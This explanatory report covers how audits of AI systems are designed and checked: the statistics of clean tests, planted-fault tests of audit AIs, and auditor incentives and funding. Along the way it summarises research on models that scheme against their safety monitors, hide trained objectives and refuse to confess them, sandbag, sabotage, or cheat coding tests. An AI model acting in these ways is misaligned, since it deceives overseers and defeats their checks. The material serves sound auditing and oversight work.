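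A companion study gave Gemini models tasks in Google's real internal safety code, where a misaligned model would have had a chance to weaken the software that monitors it. No model schemed without special prompting. The researchers also tried ten prompts that encouraged the model to act as an independent agent but gave it no hidden goal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of these prompts. The tasks were more realistic than Gram's scenarios but covered fewer situations. Google ran both studies on its own models, so they are first-party audits.

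### When the auditor model refuses to attack

Auditor models have their own safeguards. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) warned in July that existing auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user in the most dangerous scenarios, which would make audits underestimate the risk.

Suppose an auditor plans 300 attacks, but the audit AI refuses to write 90 of them and replaces another 60 with harmless requests. If the audited system handles every request it receives correctly, a careless auditor would report that it withstood 300 attacks, when it faced only 150. The missing attacks are also likely to be the most serious ones, because safeguards are designed to block them.

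The audit AI should log its refusals as tests not run. A person should also read some of the completed tests to see whether they contain the planned attack. If many do not, the auditor can try a different model or have people write those cases.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor draws 300 applications at random from the lender's year, examines each decision and finds no failures. If the system fails on a share p of applications, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, by the same reasoning that the auditor used to compare the audit copy with the live system. At p = 1%, the probability is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for any number of clean tests n is:

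upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

For a lender that decides 1,000,000 applications a year, 1% is 10,000 bad decisions. The true number may be far lower, but 300 tests cannot show that. To bring the limit down to 1,000 bad decisions, the auditor needs 3,000 clean tests, and for 100 it needs 30,000.

The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the audit AI exposes only 56% of them, as in the invented payslip sample, the limit rises to about 18,000 bad decisions. The limit applies only to applicants as a whole. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would supply only about 15 of the 300 tests, and 15 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% in that group, or 9,000 of its 50,000 members.

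This is a good reason to choose tests adaptively, with more of them where the system seems weak. But the formula then no longer applies, because it requires every application to have the same chance of selection. An audit AI might run 300 tests on forged payslips and none on seasonal workers. It might also write 300 slight variations of one case, which together provide little more evidence than a single test.

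Choosing when to stop testing causes a separate problem, even with random cases. Suppose the auditor keeps testing until 300 clean results come in a row. A system that fails 1% of the time has about an 80% chance of producing such a run within 3,000 tests. The opposite mistake is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every case and stop as soon as it shows a fault. With enough cases, an auditor who does this is certain to reject a system that meets the standard.

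### Two opposed hypotheses

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that lets the auditor choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time. It defines a failure mode as a group of cases S that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and on which the system's average score, V(S), is below the required score q. For the lender's payslip reader, ε might be 5% of applicants and q might be 95% of payslips read correctly.

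The method tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until there is strong evidence against them:

- **The model's null:** no failure mode exists, so V(S) ≥ q for every group S with a share of at least ε.
- **The auditor's null:** the auditor's strategy finds a failure mode within a budget of m cases. From some case no later than the m-th, every group it selects has V(S) < q.

If the evidence refutes the model's null, the system fails the audit. If it refutes the auditor's null, the system passes.

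The auditor accumulates evidence as if placing bets. The total starts at 1. For each test, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random case from it and multiplies the total by:

(probability of the result if the success rate is q − δ) / (probability of the result if the success rate is q)

The auditor sets δ in advance. With q = 95% and δ = 15 percentage points, a misread payslip multiplies the total by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and a correct reading multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the reader is right exactly 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, or 1, so the bet is fair. If the reader is more accurate, the auditor loses on average. Under the model's null, the auditor can't gain on average from any group it may choose, so choosing groups cleverly can't create false evidence.

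A running total with this property is called an e-process. If the null is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor rejects the model's null when the total reaches 20. In this invented example, the auditor tests seasonal workers:

| Payslips tested | Misread so far | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 3 | 11.5 |
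| 18 | 4 | 23.1 |

The auditor can report a failure mode after the 18th payslip. The risk of a false alarm would still be at most 5% even if the auditor had switched groups halfway or planned to continue to 1,000 payslips.

A pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can be more likely to reject the auditor's null when it is false than when it is true, because the strategy might still find a fault. From case m onwards, the auditor keeps a second total and bets that the success rate is above q. If the bet is on 99%, each correct reading multiplies this total by 1.04 and each misreading divides it by 5. The total needs 73 correct readings in a row to reach 20, so with m = 100 the earliest possible pass comes after 172 payslips. With a sample size fixed in advance, 59 clean results would put a failure rate below 5%.

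The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor needs no correction for testing both. But both are false when a failure mode exists and the auditor's strategy doesn't find it. The method will then tend to pass a faulty system. This isn't a statistical error, because the auditor's null was only that this particular strategy would succeed.

To treat a pass as evidence that no failure mode exists, the auditor needs a consistent strategy, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the strategy selects eventually score below q. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where failures occur can meet this condition, but a fixed checklist generally can't. The proof describes what happens as the budget grows without limit, so even with a consistent strategy, a pass with m = 100 provides weaker assurance than the theorem does.

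The definition of a failure mode also misses failures concentrated in a small group. If the reader misread every payslip from 2,000 applicants and none from anyone else, no group of 50,000 would score below 96%, and the system would meet the standard. The result also depends on the source of the randomly drawn payslips. If the audit AI writes them itself, the result applies to payslips like those, which may differ from the ones applicants send.

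Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing software learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given them in advance. The most powerful version of the test adjusted its bets to the failure rates it observed and allowed for a period of searching before the auditor found a fault.

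In simulations with science questions, a strategy given the faulty subject from the start could reach a conclusion in 15 to 25 cases. Strategies fixed in advance often passed faulty systems, and Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for robustness. Stronger strategies needed many more cases before they passed a sound system, so a quick pass may indicate a weak audit.

### Auditors weaker than their targets

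When one language model attacks another, the auditor seldom knows whether the strategy works consistently, though the attacking model's ability gives some indication. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of models in which one tried to get the other past its safeguards, as a human tester might. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

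A low attack success rate can mean either that the target is safe or that the attacker is weak. If an operator upgrades its model while the auditor keeps the old attacker, the success rate may fall even if the new model's safeguards are no better. Engels and colleagues found a similar decline with their Guards and Houdinis, but it depended heavily on the game.

The experiment with attacker–target pairs tested persuasion through conversation. An auditor with white-box access needs less skill at persuasion because it can calculate which inputs are likely to cause failure. A weaker model can also do well if specialists tell it where to look, or if it can rewind a conversation and try again many times. General ability doesn't guarantee skill at a particular test, as GPT-5's poor result with the cheerful model showed, though Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was especially good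 at simulating technical environments.

An easy way to check an attack is to run it on an older model first. Anthropic suggests trying new Petri scenarios on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If a scenario doesn't make even the older model misbehave, a clean result on a newer model is almost no evidence that the newer model behaves well. Success against the older model shows that the scenario can work, though a more capable target may still recognise it as a test. Planted faults allow a stricter check, because the auditor knows exactly what the attack should find.

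A simple search program is enough to attack the lender's decision model. The capability gap would matter much more if the lender introduced an agent that discussed loans with applicants. A report on that agent should name the attacking model and version, and state how many attacks it attempted and how many it refused to attempt. Finding no failures is weak evidence if the attacking model is a year older than the agent, and readers can't allow for that unless they know which model was used.

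## Testing the audit AI with faults whose answers are known

Readers learn little from an audit AI's name and version unless somebody has measured how often that version finds faults. But the person who measures it may also be careless or biased, and so may the person who checks the measurement. The Etzionis left this problem open when they proposed their AI Guardians. Economists have made more progress, and one of their answers is to secretly arrange faults and see whether the checker reports them. Researchers now test audit AIs this way.

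### The regress of guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) points out that answering Juvenal's question seems to require an endless series of guardians, which would make enforcement impossible. Yet people enforce many rules fairly well, so something must end the series.

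Hurwicz suggests several ways to avoid an endless chain of guards. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people obey the rules even when they could gain by breaking them, and a few of these have enough power or respect to restrain others. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corruption. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the third watches the second, and the second watches the first.

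Self-interest can be enough to motivate officials to expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who did the same with their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials advanced their careers by setting up a sting operation that led to arrests. A sting is the easiest of these methods to apply to software, because the people running it already know what an honest report should contain.

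### Paying a monitor to look

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, works out when such tests give a monitor good reason to do the job. In the example that opens the 2010 working version, Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. She is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

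Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his pay unless he counts.

Suppose that counting costs Bob effort worth £5 and that Ann takes money on 20% of nights. She pays £25 for correctly reporting a mismatch and £6.25 for correctly reporting none. (These figures are invented.)

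| What Bob does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | £10 | £5 | £5 |
| Always reports a mismatch | £5 | £0 | £5 |
| Always reports no mismatch | £5 | £0 | £5 |

Bob breaks even at these amounts, so slightly higher payments make counting his best choice. If counting costs c and Ann takes money with probability s, she has to pay him more than c/s for reporting a mismatch and more than c/(1 − s) for reporting none. The first payment becomes very large when tests are rare. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, it would have to exceed £500.

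The arrangement also works only if the person who plants a fault keeps it secret from the people who run the audit AI. In Rahman's second example, an owner occasionally tells a worker, Friday, to be idle, and pays the monitor, Robinson, for reports that match Friday's instructions. If Friday tells Robinson what the instructions were, Robinson can collect his pay without watching. Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

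The owner loses some work when Friday is idle, but Rahman notes that a harmless signal, such as a change in the colour of Friday's socks, could replace the idleness. An auditor can similarly avoid harm by planting faults in a copy of the lender's system, where they can't cause the lender to refuse a real applicant.

Under Ann's deal, if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his pay for reporting the theft. An auditor's contract should therefore attach rewards and penalties only to cases whose answers are known, and provide for investigating any other faults the auditor reports.

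Similar tests are common outside economics. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks, sometimes includes images whose quality is already known. Money motivates the firm that sells an audit AI, though not the AI itself, and secret tests also measure what the software catches. The danger of a bonus for mismatches also applies to audit AIs, because a developer who trains an AI to report as many faults as possible will probably get one that reports faults in sound systems.

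### A hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of human auditors. One team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to please reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The first team taught Claude that reward models make 52 particular mistakes, all invented by the team, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited mistakes it had not practised on, which showed that it had learned the general objective. The team also trained it never to admit this objective.

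Three of the four teams found the objective. All three could search the training data, and their breakthrough was finding the documents about reward models' mistakes. In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the key data in 90 minutes. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real audit may have no documents that explain the whole problem.

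People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can repeat it without remembering earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported giving the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internals. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early theory and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

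The researchers built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a person specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to find them among many suspicious transcripts.

### AuditBench

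Testing an audit AI on a single hidden objective can't show how it handles other faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and one of two methods was used to train it not to confess.

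An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it, in most tests with one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names up to ten behaviours that the model might be hiding. It succeeds if a judge model decides that any of them is right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times. These are some of the results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
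|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes prompts that make the target write as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Results of an audit with Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% without additional tools when they announced AuditBench in March 2026. By either figure, the plain agent failed in more than three runs out of five. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so an agent based on a current model would probably do better.

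Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on the plain agent by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered its success rate. An auditor who doesn't know which group a real fault resembles can't expect to find 58% of faults with the best tool.

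### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, using a judge model to check whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test gave the agent little or no help.

The agent often made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic tool for continuing text, the agent never called it. When the agent could write the opening of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The three best tools avoid this problem because a second model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

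Other tools misled the agent. Targets that the researchers had steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it read summaries of Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target tried to preserve itself, and missed behaviours that the plain agent would have found.

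The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer despite good evidence. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that inspects a model's internals pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another behaviour was becoming much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

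The lender's auditor should therefore test the whole audit AI, including its instructions and tools. A program that lists suspicious postcodes may work by itself, but it won't help the audit if the audit AI doesn't read the list.

### Ten guesses and no sound models

AuditBench's scoring is generous, because a run counts as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and succeed in 71% of runs without asking a question. The agent tested didn't have the list, but an auditor who reported ten possible faults to a lender, nine of them imaginary, would not have done a good job. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour.

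Including sound models in a test can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors examined five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. At first the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, because they missed one faulty model and flagged all three sound ones. Their success rate was therefore 20%, but it would have been 50% if the test had contained only the faulty models. With additional methods, they classified two of the five correctly.

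In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a more successful test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They mixed two sound models with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and an auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but a researcher who then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

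The agent had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because even the sound models in the test misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, so the result doesn't show that this audit would catch one trained to hide it.

False-alarm rates can also change from one test to the next. The checker in *EnvOS* (2026) examines records of AI agents that operate computers. In one sealed test, it caught 24 of 26 corrupted records and accepted all 10 sound ones. In another test, it caught 25 of 39 corrupted records and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 19%. The first test did not rule out a rate that high, because accepting 10 out of 10 sound records is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

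### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a regulator uses an audit AI to screen 1,000 lending systems, of which 2% are faulty. The audit AI catches half of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only ten of the 59 flags are right, or about 17%. If a share p of systems is faulty, and the audit AI catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

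share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A flag still raises the chance that a system is faulty from 2% to about 17%, which is a good reason to investigate a lender, but not to accuse it. A clean result is less informative, because it lowers the chance only to 1.1%.

A test can easily hide this problem. If the regulator tried the same audit AI on 100 faulty systems and 100 sound ones, it would flag 50 of the faulty systems and five of the sound ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate may be the same in real use as in the test if the systems are similar, but the share of correct flags will differ unless faults are equally common in both.

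When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more faults does. For example, if 2% of systems are faulty, an audit AI that caught every faulty system but flagged 5% of sound ones would be right in 29% of its flags. If it caught only half the faulty systems but flagged 1% of sound ones, it would be right in about 51%.

The regulator could also examine the 59 flagged systems again. If the second examination had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about two thirds of the systems flagged twice would be faulty. The second examination should use a different method or human examiners, because the same audit AI would tend to repeat its mistakes.

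The same calculation applies to single decisions. If 2% of the lender's 1,000,000 decisions were wrong and the audit AI had these error rates, it would flag 59,000 decisions, of which the lender had made 49,000 correctly. Reading the flagged files at ten minutes each would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people.

### A routine for the lender's auditor

People who would have to act on an audit AI's findings want evidence of how well it works. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with four practitioners who had tried a system in which AI agents help people audit shopping assistants. They asked when the agents' attack strategies had last been updated and worried that the attacks would become too similar. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Four people are a small sample, but Park and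 colleagues give a good general reason for checking the audit AI. If an audit finds fewer failures than the previous one, the audited system may have improved, or the audit AI may have changed.

**Faulty and sound copies.** At the lender, somebody outside the team that runs the audit AI should prepare the test. They copy the decision model and its conversion script and plant faults in some of the copies, such as a lower score for one district or a few monthly incomes recorded as yearly ones. The other copies need harmless changes, such as a different order of inputs, because otherwise the audit AI could do well just by noticing which copies had been altered. They also write down the answers before the test and give a hash of them to a witness, so that nobody can change them later.

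The number of sound copies determines how precisely the auditor can measure the false-alarm rate. If the audit AI flags one of 20, the true rate could be as high as 25%. If it flags 15 of 300, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Varied copies of a small decision model cost little, but 300 versions of a language model would be expensive. With only a few copies, the auditor should report a wide range rather than a single figure. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance.

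The auditor should also secretly add some altered copies to the audit AI's normal queue. An audit AI built on a language model may work differently if it can tell that it is being tested, just as the systems it audits may.

**Human review.** People should read a random sample of the audit AI's transcripts, including those with clean scores. In one scenario in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several models got a perfect score only because they never noticed that they had a reason to misbehave. Some models in version 2 of Petri similarly overlooked opportunities to misbehave.

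Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the audit AI's. When 71 people used Park and colleagues' system, they chose the same failure category as the AI detector in 96% of the cases it flagged. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The detector may have been right most of the time, but the study had no independent answers to check it against.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The auditor can use Ann's method to measure how much its reviewers contribute, by mixing some verdicts known to be wrong into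 the ones they check.

**Checks of the judge model.** The auditor should compare the judge's scores with people's here too, because confirming that the judge follows its instructions isn't enough. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automated detectors could apply their rules correctly and still give a misleading description of what an agent did. At the lender, a judge told to accept any refusal letter that gives a specific reason would be following its instructions if it accepted a letter with a specific but wrong reason.

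**Fixed versions.** The auditor should record the exact model, instructions, tools and settings, and keep them unchanged during a test. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests whether audit agents can find claims that researchers have deliberately corrupted. In each comparison, the auditing model's reasoning effort, tools and answer format stay the same, and every run starts without memory or network access. Only a verdict of "misrepresented" counts as a detection, not "uncertain". The lender's auditor should decide before testing which verdicts count as detections, because counting every doubt would make the audit AI look better than it is.

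*DiscoveryAgent* also includes runs in which the audit agent sees the report but not the records behind it. The lender's auditor could also withhold the applicants' files in some runs. If the audit AI found just as many faults without the files, it could not be relying on them, and might be guessing from the way people had written the test cases.

**Retesting after every change.** A new model, a rewritten instruction or an additional tool can make the audit AI worse, as several tools did in AuditBench. After any change, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same copies and compare the faults and false alarms that only one version reports. The auditor should also set aside some planted faults that nobody uses to improve the audit AI, and replace them from time to time. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data, so a future audit AI may have learned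 some of AuditBench's answers in training.

### Where the checking can stop

Planted faults end the regress of auditors checking auditors at one point, because people can tell whether the audit AI is right about them without a better auditor. The person who lowered a district's score knows about the fault, and anyone else can confirm it by comparing two files, which is far easier than judging whether an audit was thorough.

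Rahman also argues that the series of monitors can end because a monitor's shortcut matters only if some test could expose it. Suppose Bob weighs the cash instead of counting it. If nothing anyone could do to the till would make his reports differ from those of someone who counts, then weighing finds every mismatch that counting would, and Ann has no reason to object. If weighing misses some mismatches, Ann can arrange one of those and catch him.

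Testing an audit AI with planted faults works only if the person preparing the test can plant the faults that matter. Ann can probably think of most ways to tamper with a till, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a lending system can fail. The person preparing the test may also choose easy faults, out of carelessness or to help a colleague. Three audit firms could reduce that risk by testing each other in a circle like Hurwicz's, though this would fail if all three agreed to set easy tests. Back-checks and official inspections provide a check from outside the group.

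Even a test run honestly leaves the detection rate for real faults uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the audit AI finds 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones. If it also finds 75% of real faults, about two remain. But planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one specific behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, which a fault that developed gradually might not. If the audit AI finds only a quarter of real faults, 18 remain, and the test can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

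The answers to a test can also be wrong. In the second *EnvOS* test, 19 of the expected answers were in dispute after scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults their models had before training, so the agent could report a real problem and get no credit. The lender's "sound" copies could contain a fault nobody has noticed. People should investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it as one.

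When a complaint, a newspaper investigation or another source reveals a real fault, the auditor should add it to the test. Running the audit AI on the version of the system that contained the fault shows whether the audit AI would have found it. A few such cases can't give a precise detection rate, but they don't depend on anyone's ability to invent realistic faults.

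## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor with an excellent audit AI can still leave the worst findings out of its report, and has a reason to if the operator can hire a more lenient firm next year. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment on factory inspections that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

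### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at one plant, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. Even so, an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and plants paid only about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

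The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
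4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

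Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency, and randomly assigned auditors still need a fee high enough to pay for the measurements. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked could keep the money and also accept a bribe.

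Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI audits differ in several ways. A back-check requires measuring the same thing a second time. At the lender, another firm could do this by rereading a random 20% of the payslips the auditor examined. If the auditor had falsified ten results, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A conclusion such as "this model poses little risk of catastrophe" is much harder to back-check, because two honest evaluators can disagree about it.

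Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, but far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model. Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that often punished plants for exceeding them, whereas more honest audits of AI may change little where nobody acts on the results.

### Five ways to pay

Under the Gujarat arrangement, the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor. In most AI audits the operator does both, but there are alternatives.

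| Who pays | At the lender | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The lender hires a firm and can replace it | Quick to arrange | The auditor may be lenient to keep the client |
| Pooled fund | Many lenders pay into a fund, which picks their auditors | No auditor depends on one lender's goodwill | The lenders may jointly influence the fund |
| Public body | The financial regulator does the audit or appoints a firm | Most independent of the lender | Short of specialists and computing power |
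| Philanthropy | A foundation pays a university group | The lender has no control over the money | Grants can end, and the lender can refuse access |
| Insurer | The lender's liability insurer requires an audit | The insurer loses money if the audit misses a costly fault | The insurer has little interest in harm that leads to no claims |

**Operators** can raise large sums quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

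Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, is the best-known example of what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this case to argue for a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

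*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that even the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year, and by that figure the smallest of these contributions would cover one company's audit. The plan is also the closest of the five to the Gujarat arrangement. But contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company that disliked its audit could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, to launch the fund, which would give the companies influence over its first rules.

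In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They rate public bodies as the most independent auditors but the least flexible in resources such as staff, money and computing power. They estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees.

A public body can also appoint private auditors, who then have a reason to do good work because the public body decides whether to hire them again, whereas auditors rehired by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and leave most black-box tests and reviews of company governance to private firms under public oversight. They rated idealised types of auditor and did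 not measure how well each type performs.

**Philanthropy** funds METR, a nonprofit evaluator that says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable to support a whole profession. Donors also can't force a company to give auditors access.

**Insurers** have paid for inspections since the 19th century. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection organisations. An insurer that charges less after a favourable audit wants the audit to be accurate, because it pays for accidents. But a lender's insurer loses nothing when the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, unless the applicant can claim compensation. Koivula and Tlaie therefore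 want clear liability laws as well. They add that AI risks can be global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor has to learn what goes on inside the operator, no matter who pays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his own company to this in September. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

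Amodei cites banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside bank staff. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could answer the objection if it also limited a company's power to remove the evaluators.

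The argument for working inside the company is that outsiders see too little, as an earlier review by METR (2026) illustrates. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Evaluators can find gaps in a company's argument by reading its report, but they often need access to fill them.

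Documents alone aren't enough either, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none.

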